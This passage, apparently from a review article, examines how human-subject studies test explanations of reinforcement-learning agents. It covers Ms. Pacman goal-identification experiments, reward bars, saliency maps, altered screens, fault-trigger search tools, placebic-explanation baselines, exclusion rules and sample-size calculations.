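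With the action description, people did best on the survival agent (46.5 per cent) and averaged about 23 per cent on the others. This was partly because they favoured the answer "survive", which they chose 144 times out of 400, compared with 59 times for pills and ghosts. If they had chosen answers at these rates without reading the explanations, they would have been right about survival 36 per cent of the time and about pills and ghosts 15 per cent. Their average would still have been 25 per cent, because each goal was the right answer equally often, so 25 per cent is the chance level for the overall scores but not for individual goals.

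With the training video, people were best at identifying the agent that hunts pills and ghosts (69.3 per cent) and worst at identifying the dot-eater (40.5 per cent), which they often mistook for the hunter. They also mistook the agent that loses lives for the hunter 28 times, and identified it correctly 45 times. Running towards ghosts serves both agents' goals, so a short clip may not be enough to tell them apart.

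### How people misread the saliency maps

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. People most often mistook the dot-eater for the hunter, the hunter for the survivor, the survivor for the hunter, and the agent that loses lives for the dot-eater. Towers and colleagues suggest that the screen features people consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to neural networks.

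These results are only weak evidence that people consistently misread the maps. With four possible answers, random guessing would make a wrong answer the most popular for all four goals about a third of the time (0.75⁴ = 0.32). The clearest case is the agent that loses lives, which received 37 votes for "eat dots" when guessing would have produced about 25. The safest conclusion is that people learned almost nothing about the goal from the maps.

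*Explain Your Move* (2019), which introduced SARFA, reports more favourable results. It describes human studies with chess positions and concludes that people find SARFA's maps easier to interpret than those of existing methods. This does not necessarily contradict the less favourable findings, because a map can be clearer than others without revealing the agent's goal.

### Confident answers that were wrong

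Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. This table gives the number of right answers at each level of confidence, with percentages in brackets:

| Explanation | Very unconfident | Unconfident | Neutral | Confident | Very confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training video | 4 of 5 (80%) | 10 of 32 (31%) | 45 of 92 (49%) | 119 of 213 (56%) | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| Reward forecast | 9 of 16 (56%) | 22 of 72 (31%) | 43 of 132 (33%) | 55 of 149 (37%) | 11 of 31 (35%) |
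| Action description | 5 of 9 (56%) | 12 of 42 (29%) | 37 of 129 (29%) | 51 of 172 (30%) | 10 of 48 (21%) |
| Saliency map | 3 of 14 (21%) | 14 of 83 (17%) | 29 of 115 (25%) | 34 of 143 (24%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |

When people were more confident in their answers about the training video, they were also more often right, except for five answers at the bottom of the confidence scale. With the other explanations, confidence was a poor indication of whether an answer was right. People were confident or very confident in 220 of their 400 answers about the action description, but only 28 per cent of those 220 were right.

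Towers and colleagues say that accuracy with the action description fell with each step up in confidence, but in their table it barely changes across the three middle levels. Only 10 of the 48 "very confident" answers (20.8 per cent) were right, and guessing would have produced 12. The most confident answers were therefore no better than guesses, but the sample is too small to show that they were worse.

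The overall ratings were just as misleading. When participants rated how well each explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal, the training video averaged 3.56 out of 5 and the action description 3.50, although people were right almost twice as often with the video. An action description such as "The agent will move right" is very easy to understand, which may explain its rating. The reward forecast ranked last on confidence, ease and understanding, despite having the second-highest accuracy.

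### What the Ms. Pacman study leaves open

Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing. Participants answered only four questions per explanation, so a single mistake lowered their score by 25 percentage points. The researchers checked comprehension at the start but didn't check attention later. The agents sometimes made moves that didn't serve their goals, and an accurate explanation of such a move could suggest the wrong goal.

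The study had no condition without an explanation, so it didn't measure how well people could do from the game screens alone. They should have averaged 25 per cent, though, because the screen alone couldn't reveal the answer. The researchers used 20 screens and explained each one for all four agents.

The more serious gap is that no group watched ordinary footage of the agent. The most successful explanation was a clip of the agent playing, taken from a similar moment in its training, and a plain recording of the finished agent might have worked just as well. People learned more about the goal from watching several moves than from a saliency map or a sentence about the next move, but the study doesn't show that choosing the clip this way adds anything.

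### Asking which reward an agent prefers

Septon and colleagues asked more narrowly which of two rewards an agent put first, or whether it was indifferent between them. In one study, 127 people judged four highway-driving agents. One of these earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-most lane. In the other study, 159 people judged three Ms. Pacman agents, which preferred dots, energy pills and blue ghosts respectively.

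The researchers divided participants into four groups. Two groups saw a policy summary made up of high-stakes moments, and two saw moments picked at random from the agent's play. Within each pair, one group watched short videos and the other saw still images with reward-decomposition bars.

People with reward bars did significantly better in both games. Choosing high-stakes moments helped only in Ms. Pacman, and only for people without bars. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the bars may have matched the question too closely. If the bar for dots is taller than the bar for ghosts in every image, a person can rank the two without knowing how the agent plays.

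The bars helped less when an agent only slightly preferred one goal to another. Even in the group that saw both bars and high-stakes moments, only 55 per cent of answers correctly put speed ahead of lane changes for the driving agent described above. The groups that saw videos without bars scored 26 per cent with high-stakes moments and 18 per cent with random ones. Both did worse than the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three possible answers, perhaps because a lane change is easier to see than a change of speed. For the agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to dots, no group scored above 31 per cent. Septon and colleagues cite these two cases as signs that high-stakes moments can add to what people learn from the bars, but they chose the cases afterwards, and the difference between the two groups with bars was not significant overall.

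Better performance again failed to produce better ratings. People with bars were no more satisfied or confident than people who watched high-stakes videos.

### Summaries with saliency maps

Clips and saliency maps, unlike reward bars, work with an agent that has already been trained. Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested the two together with 133 people in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (2021). They used three Ms. Pacman agents: one learned from the ordinary score, one earned reward only for energy pills, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it.

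The researchers had to adjust the usual formula for choosing high-stakes moments. Ms. Pacman has nine joystick actions, and several do the same thing, so an agent may ignore some of them and never learn accurate Q-values for them. The gap between the best and worst action then means little. They used the gap between the best two:

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − second-highest Q(s,a)

Participants watched a summary of each agent and ticked up to three objects that mattered most to its strategy. They gained a point for each object connected with the agent's goal or with its main source of information, and lost half a point or a point for others. These are the average totals over the three agents:

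| Clips shown | Without saliency maps | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random moments | 1.50 | 0.73 |
| High-stakes moments | 2.50 | 2.55 |

The choice of clips made a large difference, but the saliency maps brought no significant improvement. The maps may have made people who saw random moments do worse, but the planned one-sided tests could detect only improvements. When people described the strategy in their own words, the maps seemed to help a little, mainly because more people noticed that the agents responded to the area around Ms. Pacman. That gain could be due to chance (p = 0.088).

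In this task, people mentioned the maps in fewer than one in three of the reasons they gave for their answers. In pilot sessions, some people thought that an agent with highlights all over the screen must be good because it was considering more information, when in fact it had not yet learned what was important.

The answer key is also questionable. Two of the authors wrote it, and the paper concedes that nobody can yet be certain how an agent reasons. An agent that earns reward only for energy pills may find them without responding to the pills on the screen as a person would. A faithful saliency map could then lead people to an answer that doesn't match the key.

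Participants also chose which of two agents should play on their behalf and earned a bonus if they picked the higher scorer. People who saw high-stakes clips chose correctly in 2.1 of three comparisons on average. People who saw random clips averaged 1.63, only slightly more than the 1.5 expected from guessing. Adding saliency maps did not significantly change either figure.

### Altered screens

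*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) replaced the saliency maps with visual counterfactuals, which are altered screens that are supposed to make the agent choose a different move. Suppose Ms. Pacman takes a detour to a pill. If she takes the direct route when a ghost is removed from the screen, the ghost was probably the reason for the detour.

To make such screens, the researchers sorted thousands of real screens by the action the agent took. They then trained a network to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another, much as image software can turn a horse into a zebra without changing the background. The training penalised unrealistic images, images that did not match the new action, and unnecessary changes.

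All participants saw five high-stakes moments for each of three agents, which focused on blue ghosts, energy pills and avoiding ghosts. They earned a point for each agent if they named its key object and no other, though naming Ms. Pacman didn't count either way. The 30 people who saw only the original screens averaged 0.80 out of 3. Another 28 people, who also saw altered screens made with Olson and colleagues' older method, averaged 1.18, and 23 people with the new method averaged 1.65. Picking one of the five objects other than Ms. Pacman at random for each agent would average 0.60.

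The uneven group sizes are a concern. The researchers recruited 30 people per group and then removed careless participants, including any who never looked at the altered screens for an agent. The group without explanations had no altered screens, so nobody in it could fail that check. The researchers removed seven people from the new method's group and none from the group without explanations, so those who remained in the new method's group may have been more diligent. But even if all seven had scored zero, that group's average would have been about 1.27, still well above 0.80.

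Many of the explanations were false. When the researchers fed the altered screens back to the three Ms. Pacman agents, the agents took the stated action only 46 to 59 per cent of the time with the new method's screens, depending on the agent, and 20 to 28 per cent with the older method's. People still learned something from the explanations. They had to identify which object mattered to the agent, and an altered screen can reveal that by changing the right object, even if the change is too small or crude to alter the agent's move. The same screens would be a poor guide to what the agent would do without the ghost.

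Knowing more about the agents did not help participants choose which one should play for them. The groups did not differ significantly, whether the goal was to score more points or to survive longer. Huber and colleagues point out that this choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can outscore one that survives longer if it eats blue ghosts, but people tend to assume that the agent that survives longer will score more.

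People who saw no altered screens were more satisfied than people who saw the older kind (3.77 against 3.20 out of 5), and the new kind did not improve satisfaction. Some participants complained about visual glitches.

Huber and colleagues compare their result with the two earlier studies. They report that participants scored 37 per cent of the maximum with saliency maps, 50 per cent with their altered screens and 60 per cent with reward bars. (An average of 1.65 out of 3 is in fact 55 per cent.) This ranking means little because the tasks differed. People ticked objects with penalties in one study, had to name a single object in another and compared pairs of rewards in the third.

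### Finding a blind spot

Altered screens worked best in the study that introduced them. Olson and colleagues recruited 60 people who were not experts in machine learning, about half of them undergraduates. After playing Space Invaders for five minutes, participants watched one full game by the normal agent and one by the agent that could not see its own ship. The researchers told them that one agent was malfunctioning and asked which it was and what it couldn't see: aliens, bullets, ship or barriers.

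Participants then studied ten explanations for each agent and ticked the objects they thought it was paying attention to. Half the participants saw altered screens, and the other half saw real screens, which a program found by searching 25 million recorded moments for the most similar one in which the agent acted differently. All participants then saw a chart of their total ticks and answered the two questions again.

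| Explanation | Chose the faulty agent before | Chose it after | Also named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered screens | 17 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Similar real screens | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 5 of 30 |

Nobody in either group had named the fault before seeing the explanations. Someone guessing both answers would be right one time in eight, or about four times in 30. The fall from 19 to 14 could be due to chance, but the real screens clearly didn't help people choose the agent. The real screens often differed from the original in many ways, and in some the ship had moved, which hid the fault. The success of the altered screens can't be due to the practice or the chart, because both groups had the same ones.

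That success depended on noticing that the ship never moved in the faulty agent's altered screens, although the aliens and bullets changed. Huber and colleagues observe that this is easier than working out a strategy. They later tested the older method on the same two agents and found that its altered screens produced the stated action only 17 or 18 per cent of the time. The explanations were therefore mostly wrong about what the agent would do, even though they correctly showed what it ignored.

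The researchers also used a stronger setting when generating images for the faulty agent, so that the changes would be easy to see. A developer who didn't know which agent was faulty would have no reason to use a different setting for one of them. Developers also don't normally know in advance that there is a fault, or have a list of four places to look.

### Searching for the trigger of a fault

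Some faults appear only in particular circumstances. To find one, a person has to guess the circumstances and look for cases that would disprove the guess, which is difficult when somebody else has chosen the clips. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Avni and Amir (2023) built a tool that lets people search recordings of an agent. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) describe the tool more fully in an extended paper with the same title.

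The user fills in drop-down menus for how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. The program turns the choices into a formula of temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. A request for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and stays behind a car until it reaches lane 4 becomes:

(lane 1 ∧ behind) ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

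Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step" and U means "until". The program then searches its library for stretches of play that fit the formula.

In a first study, Amitai and colleagues tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. They analysed answers from 38 people, who matched queries to videos or descriptions, choosing from four options. About 90 per cent chose correctly on four of the six questions. This shows that they understood the tool, which they needed to do before they could use it to learn about the agent.

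In the second study, a debugging task, the agent drove normally until it was in lane 2 with another car directly below it on the screen. A different policy then took over and tried to crash. Thirteen graduate students looked for the trigger while thinking aloud. Eight used the search tool, and five had 40 high-stakes clips to page through. After watching two clips of the fault, everyone proposed triggers, then used the recordings to test them. Amitai and colleagues gave 3 points for the exact trigger alone, 2 if it was among several guesses and 1 for a partly correct answer.

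| Tool | Average score for first guesses | Average score for final answer | Found the exact trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 1.00 | 1.88 | 4 of 8 |
| High-stakes clips | 2.00 | 1.40 | 1 of 5 |

The group that saw high-stakes clips made better first guesses. Four of its five members named the right trigger after two clips, but three of those four later switched to a vaguer answer. One person watched 108 clips and still ended with a partial answer. This person had explained that more clips of the same kind would not help because "I need to refute".

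The students with the search tool could do that. One suspected that the agent had trouble in lane 2 when there was a car below, and searched for clips with both conditions, in which the agent seemed to lose control. The student then searched for clips with a car below in other lanes, and for clips in lane 2 generally, and rejected the simpler explanations that either condition alone was responsible. This resembles testing a hunch by altering the game, except that the student had to find suitable cases among existing recordings.

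The scores alone are weak evidence that the search tool helps. If five of the 13 students would have found the trigger regardless of the tool they used, randomly dividing the students into groups would favour the search tool at least this much about one time in three. One of the study's authors also sat with every participant. The menus included both parts of the trigger, "lane 2" and "above" another car, so participants could always select the answer. A fault that depended on something missing from the menus, such as the distance to the next car, would have been much harder to find. The sessions are better evidence of how people search than of how often they succeed.

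Developers face a similar search with agents built from language models, where the mistake may be anywhere in a long exchange of messages. In 2025, Epperson and colleagues studied 14 people using AGDebugger, a tool for teams of such agents that lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and run the team again from there. They recorded how people tried to steer the agents and found that going back to an earlier message was important for debugging. Testing whether such a tool helps people find more faults would require known faults and a comparison with people who look for them without it.

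### Which explanations helped with which question

No kind of explanation helped with everything, and some helped with one question and failed at another that sounds much the same:

| Question | Helped | Did not clearly help |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four goals does the agent have? | Training video | Saliency map, action description; reward forecast, except for one goal |
| Which of two rewards does it prefer? | Reward bars; high-stakes clips in Ms. Pacman | High-stakes clips on the highway |
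| Which objects matter to it? | High-stakes clips, altered screens | Saliency maps |
| Which agent should play for me? | High-stakes clips | Saliency maps, altered screens |
| Which agent has a blind spot, and for what? | Altered screens | Similar real screens |
| What triggers the fault? | Searchable clips, on thin evidence | High-stakes clips |

People mostly succeeded when the explanation showed the answer almost directly. For example, reward bars display the agent's preferences, and an object that never changes in altered screens is one that the agent ignores. When people had to take a further step, such as inferring a goal from highlights or choosing an agent from what they knew of its strategy, the explanation usually didn't help. Footage of the agent's behaviour is a partial exception, because it helped with several questions without directly showing the answer to any of them.

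This is awkward for a developer who doesn't yet know what is wrong, so can't choose the explanation that would show it. Amitai and colleagues suggest starting with high-stakes clips for a general impression, then searching for particular situations. Their small study somewhat supports that order, since the students with high-stakes clips made the best first guesses and the students with the search tool were better at checking theirs.

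## Building a valid basis of comparison

An explanation helped somebody only if they did better than they would have without it. People who watched the training videos of the Ms. Pacman agents scored 53 per cent, against 25 per cent for guessing, but it is unclear whether they would have done worse with ordinary footage. A comparison group can answer that kind of question, but the choice of group determines what the study tests, so a researcher who picks the wrong one can get a significant result that has no bearing on the claim.

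### Better than what?

Suppose a researcher shows people reward bars for some of the Ms. Pacman agent's moves, then asks them to predict its moves at new junctions. What a higher score means depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | What a higher score with reward bars would show |
|---|---|
| Guessing | People know something about the agent, from whatever source |
| The same footage with no explanation | The bars add something to watching the agent |
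| A plain description, "The agent will move right" | The bars add something to knowing the move |
| A placebic explanation, "The agent is going right because that is its best move" | The content of the bars matters, not just the presence of a reason |
| Bars from a different agent | Information about this particular agent matters |
| The same numbers in a sentence | The format matters |
| Saliency maps, a rival method | Bars work better than maps, for any of several reasons |

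Guessing is the weakest comparison because people can beat it without the explanation. If people who see the explanation correctly predict 70 per cent of an agent's moves from four options, they are far above the 25 per cent expected by chance. But if people who only watched footage of the agent predict 68 per cent, the explanation added two points at most. An explanation can even make people's predictions worse and still leave them above chance.

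*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) illustrates a better design. Twenty people looked at sets of four responses from a language model and picked which of four objectives best described the trend in them, so chance was 25 per cent. For half of the 400 judgements, a program had chosen the responses to make the trend clear, and for the other half it had drawn them at random. The random sets show how much people can work out from any four responses.

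Studies of explanations in reinforcement learning usually include a comparison group that receives no explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations of an agent's failures and 33 to receive none. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including such a group in every study, partly to reveal questions that people answer in a biased way. They add that a plain description of the agent's next action can sometimes be used as the baseline instead, since people often give explanations that others would call descriptions.

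Bars from a different agent make a tougher control, but they can mislead people. If people see a dot-eater's bars alongside a ghost hunter's moves, they may learn the wrong preferences and do worse than people who see no bars. The difference between the groups then includes the harm from the wrong bars as well as the benefit of the right ones.

Using a rival method as the baseline raises a similar problem. In *CausalXRL*, the control group could go back through earlier states and inspect SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its input features, but could not see the causal models under test. If people do better with causal models than with SHAP values, the causal models may have helped, or the SHAP values may have confused people. The checklist in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) therefore calls for a baseline without explanations and, when methods are compared, another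 baseline such as random explanations.

### Reasons that contain no information

The idea of a placebic explanation comes from an experiment at a library photocopier. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people about to use the machine whether a researcher could go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", and others heard a real one, "because I'm in a rush". When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed without a reason, 93 per cent with the empty reason and 94 per cent with the real one. People were less willing to accept an empty reason when the inconvenience was greater. Langer and colleagues proposed that people consider the content of a reason carefully only when something prompts them to.

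Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same three conditions with a diet app. Thirty people, ten per condition, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The placebic version contained sentences such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The real version described how the app used the details to calculate calories and nutrients. (There was no algorithm, and everyone saw the same meals.)

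| Out of ten people | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the recommended salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Eiband and colleagues describe these results without testing them statistically, which is sensible with groups of ten. All the participants had a background in computing. The placebic text for the salad was also flawed because it promised that the recommendation would give the best result. That promise is information, though dubious, and the group without explanations may not have seen it. Three people who rejected the salad mentioned the promise. Even so, the ratings of trust and understanding are striking, and Eiband and colleagues reasonably conclude that a study needs a placebic baseline to separate the effect of an explanation's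 content from the effect of getting any explanation. Ooge, Kato and Verbert, in *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, later used the same three conditions with 37 adolescents and an app that recommends mathematics exercises.

### Chess puzzles with three kinds of help

*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared placebic explanations with "actionable" ones, which give people new information they can use. Online workers practised two tactics on up to ten chess puzzles. In a fork, one piece attacks two others at once. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one behind it. Each puzzle required two correct moves.

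After a wrong move in practice, an AI assistant recommended the right one. One group got no explanation with it. The second got a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and the third an actionable one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". Everyone then had up to five test puzzles without explanations. The score for each puzzle rewarded both speed and accuracy:

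score = 1 / √(number of moves × number of seconds)

Someone who solved a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds scored 0.129, and someone who needed 48 seconds scored 0.102. As it happens, those are the average test scores of the actionable and placebic groups:

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
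| People in the test, before and after filtering | 29 → 20 | 31 → 25 | 37 → 25 |
| Test attempts, before and after filtering | 111 → 63 | 125 → 70 | 135 → 75 |

On the test puzzles, the actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group (p = 0.024) but not than the group without explanations. During practice, the placebic group did significantly better than the group without explanations (also p = 0.024), but it lost that advantage in the test.

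The final questionnaire showed no significant differences in satisfaction with the practice (p = 0.50), satisfaction with the assistant (p = 0.85) or how well people thought the assistant explained things (p = 0.21). Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that people would be more satisfied with placebic explanations than with none, but the results didn't support this. They also conclude that people found placebic and actionable explanations equally satisfying, but a non-significant difference among fewer than 100 people is weak evidence that they are equal.

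The filtering is the most serious weakness. To keep only genuine attempts, the researchers removed any that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, which cut the number of participants from 97 to 70. But somebody who leaves a puzzle unfinished may have learned nothing from the practice, which is what the test should detect.

The filter kept 56 or 57 per cent of attempts in every group, so it did not obviously favour any of them. These figures also suggest that actionable explanations hardly changed how many puzzles people could finish within the limits. The explanations improved speed, or the number of moves, on the puzzles people finished. The statistical tests also appear to compare individual attempts, which are not independent because each person contributed about three.

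Explanations also interrupted the practice by briefly blurring the rest of the screen, while the group without explanations could carry on. The groups with actionable and placebic explanations had the same interruptions, so these affect only the comparison with no explanation. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that annoyance cancelled out some of the explanations' benefit.

Finally, the researchers wrote the explanations themselves, so their results show what a good explanation can do but not whether a program can produce one. Because a fork is a fact about the board, people could also learn to spot forks without learning how the assistant chose its moves.

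### The same comparison with pensions

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) repeated their earlier design on a less familiar task. They asked 189 people, in three equal groups, to work out the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension. An actionable explanation might be that a person with a long life ahead should claim later to increase the monthly payments. The placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 produces the most benefit in the long run.

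On the test, the actionable group was wrong by 2.52 years on average, the group without explanations by 2.87 and the placebic group by 3.05. Again, only the difference between the actionable and placebic groups was significant (p = 0.0025). The difference between the actionable group and the group without explanations was not (p = 0.073). When the researchers instead compared the bonuses people earned for accuracy, the actionable group did better than both other groups.

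This time, the researchers also tested for equality by deciding how large a difference would matter and checking whether they could rule it out. Errors in the placebic group and the group without explanations differed by less than half a year, and satisfaction with the assistant differed by less than half a point out of seven between the placebic and actionable groups. The satisfaction result is much better evidence that people liked the two kinds of explanation equally.

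The placebic group had the worst test results in both studies, though never significantly worse than the group without explanations. Compared with the placebic group alone, actionable explanations would seem to reduce error by 0.53 years, but compared with no explanation, they reduced it by 0.35 years. A placebic baseline can therefore slightly exaggerate an explanation's benefit, which is a good reason to include both baselines.

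Placebic explanations also did not make people more satisfied with the practice in either study. Shymanski and colleagues describe other mixed results. Liu found that placebic explanations increased trust when people thought they came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine, whereas Pias and colleagues found that they strongly increased agreement with a classifier. Researchers therefore have to measure the placebo effect in their own study rather than subtract an assumed amount.

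### What the groups should have in common

A comparison group isolates one ingredient only if everything else is equal. For explanations of agents, that means at least the following:

- The agent. Two agents trained on the same rewards may play differently, so every group should see the same policy. Someone who wants to make a general claim about a method needs several agents. Towers and colleagues trained one for each goal, so some of the differences they found between goals may be quirks of those four agents.
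- The states. Towers and colleagues collected five answers for every combination of screen, goal and explanation. Without this kind of balance, one method might get the easy screens.
- The information. If one group sees the agent's next ten moves and another sees only the current screen, the test says little about how either method explains them.
- Time. In the pension study, each group had seven and a half minutes for ten practice cases, so people with explanations had to read them in time that others could spend on the cases.
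- Training. People need a short lesson before they can read a reward chart. The control group should get an equally long introduction to the game.
- Incentives. In a pilot of the chess study, people earned bonuses only for puzzles without mistakes, and they stopped trying after a slip. The researchers then changed the rule so that each mistake cost a fifth of the bonus.

Information is probably the hardest of these to equalise. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, had two language models write explanations of a program's forecasts of household electricity use. The same two models, in place of human readers, then judged how far off each forecast was. The text repeated numbers such as SHAP values and the program's average error, so the fair comparison was between readers who saw the text with the numbers and readers who saw only the numbers. Readers with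 both were right 39.2 per cent of the time, and readers with only the numbers 41.7 per cent. Readers with neither were right 35.8 per cent of the time, so a careless comparison would have credited the text with a small gain. (None of these differences was significant.)

Differences in format can also confound a comparison. Towers and colleagues ranked four explanations in different formats, as people would encounter them, but their results can't show whether the video ranked first because of its content or its format. Tambwekar and Gombolay avoided this problem by presenting the same driving rules in four formats.

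### Comparing people with themselves

Participants differ in skill and patience, so it is efficient to give each person every kind of explanation and compare that person's scores across conditions. The disadvantage is that people carry what they learn in one condition into the next.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people predict an agent's next move first without an explanation and then with one. Their second predictions may improve through practice alone, so this design needs an extra group that predicts twice without an explanation. Reversing the order wouldn't solve the problem, because people can't forget an explanation once they have read it.

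When each participant uses several explanation methods, researchers usually randomise the order, as Towers and colleagues did. This spreads the effect of learning from earlier methods evenly but does not remove it. Someone who has just watched videos of a ghost hunter may use that knowledge to interpret a saliency map five minutes later, which would make the map seem more useful than it is. Analysing only the first method each person saw is a useful check. With 100 participants and four methods, that leaves about 25 people per method, so the check can detect only large effects.

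If each person sees only one kind of explanation, experience with one kind can't affect how they respond to another, but the groups may differ from the start. Random assignment balances the groups on average, but in a small study they can still differ by chance. In the debugging study by Amitai and colleagues, four of the five people in the group with high-stakes clips guessed the trigger before seeing the clips, compared with two of the eight in the group with the search tool before they used it. Researchers can detect such a difference and adjust for it by giving participants a short test before the explanations.

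### Deciding in advance whom to exclude

Online participants sometimes click through a study without reading it. Researchers catch some of them with attention checks, such as a question that tells people to select a particular answer. It is best to exclude people before assigning them to groups. In *CausalXRL*, people had three attempts to pass a quiz before the main task, and everyone passed on the first attempt. Excluding people later is riskier, especially if the check applies only to one group, as it did when Huber and colleagues removed people who had never looked at the altered screens.

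Exclusions that depend on performance are riskier still, as the chess study shows. Excluding questions carries the same risk. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, tested 120 people and removed one question afterwards. This can be justified, for instance if a question turns out to be ambiguous, but readers need the results both with and without it.

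Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, the main measure, the exclusion rules and the planned sample size before collecting data. The choice of main measure matters. In the pension study, actionable explanations beat no explanation on bonuses but not on errors, although the researchers calculated both from the same answers. If a researcher tests five independent measures at the 5 per cent level and the explanation affects none of them, there is still a 23 per cent chance that at least one will be significant. Preregistration lets readers tell which analyses were planned, and researchers can still add others later.

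### How many people a study needs

Suppose people identify an agent's goal 25 per cent of the time without an explanation, and a researcher hopes to detect a rise to 35 per cent. The usual target is 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of a significant result if the difference is real. With a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, the number of answers per group is roughly:

n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

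Here p₁ is 0.35, p₂ is 0.25 and p is their average, 0.30. The value 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent significance level and 0.842 from the power. The result is (1.270 + 0.542)² / 0.01, or about 329 answers per group.

The formula assumes independent answers. If each person gives four answers, that person's answers will be correlated, because someone who understands the first explanation will probably understand the next. The researcher therefore multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between them. With four answers and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.6. The study then needs about 526 answers per group, which requires 132 people per group and 264 in total.

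Asking more questions helps less than one might expect:

| Answers per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 329 |
| 4 | 132 |
| 8 | 99 |
| 20 | 79 |

Asking each person more questions never reduces the number of people needed below 66 per group. The correlation is a guess until someone runs a pilot. The size of the effect matters far more. With four answers per person, 19 people per group would be enough to detect a rise from 25 to 53 per cent.

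Doing better than chance doesn't show that the explanation helped, but chance is a tempting comparison because it requires fewer participants. By the same arithmetic, a researcher needs only about 63 people in total, less than a quarter of the earlier sample size, to show that a single group with a true accuracy of 35 per cent does better than a fixed chance level of 25 per cent.

Many analyses ignore the correlation between answers. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* used a binomial test, which treats all judgements as independent. If each of the 20 people made ten judgements per method, with a correlation of 0.2 between judgements by the same person, the 200 judgements per method would carry about as much information as 71 independent ones. A mixed-effects model is better, as it estimates both the effect of the explanation and how much people and questions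 vary. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one to account for repeated decisions by the same person and for the difficulty of each text.

### When human explanations are a fair standard

Doshi-Velez and Kim's demanding baseline, an explanation written by a person, is fair if the writer knows how the agent works. A developer who has moved the pills and ghosts around and watched how the agent responded can accurately explain why it turned right. A good player who explains why they would have turned right is describing their own reasoning instead of the agent's. If a program's explanation helps people as much as the developer's does, the result is impressive.

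Human intuition is an even worse standard for accuracy. Suppose researchers ask people to mark the parts of the screen that matter in the maze game Amidar, then grade saliency maps by how well they match those marks. When Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score, their agent played differently, so an accurate map of that agent should highlight the score. Few human players would mark it, so a false map that left out the score would get a better grade than the accurate one.

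People also penalise unfamiliar reasoning when they judge the system itself. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to humans. People who saw the less meaningful explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy, even though they had seen its answers. Odd reasons can be a warning sign, so the low estimates might be defensible as guesses about new images, but they were wrong about the performance people had seen.

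Even experience with a system doesn't make intuition about it reliable. When Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tried their explanations on a real self-driving car, the driver was wrong about why the car had behaved as it did. An explanation that agreed with the driver would have seemed better but been less accurate.

It makes sense to check an explanation's content against the agent but its form against people, because only people can establish whether a sentence is readable or a tactic is simple enough to use. The chess explanations referred to forks because human players can apply that concept to the next puzzle, whereas a faithful list of the numbers in a chess program would have taught them nothing.

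### Toy games and shared benchmarks

Most of the agents in these studies play small games. Gyevnar and Towers consider this a necessary first step, since small worlds take few resources to run and are easy to control, but they want the field to move on to environments closer to those where people will use agents. In a small grid, people may need only one rule, such as "avoid blue". If a method explains every available action, its explanations become unreadable when there are hundreds of actions. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues' experiment with a real car, published in *Nature* in 2026, shows that more realistic tests are possible.

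Gyevnar and Towers also point out that researchers can't compare results across studies, even when they use objective measures, because the field has no standard benchmarks. A benchmark would need fixed agents, states, questions and instructions. Towers and colleagues have published their networks, goals, explanations and anonymised answers, so another team could add a fifth explanation to the same test.

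But that team couldn't compare its result directly with the old 53 per cent. Benchmarks for image classifiers can reuse the same photographs for years, whereas a benchmark for explanations needs new people each time, and they may be more careful or better paid than the last group. The team would have to repeat at least one of the old conditions with its new participants. Researchers would also be tempted to tune their explanations to a popular benchmark's questions.

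### Language models in place of participants

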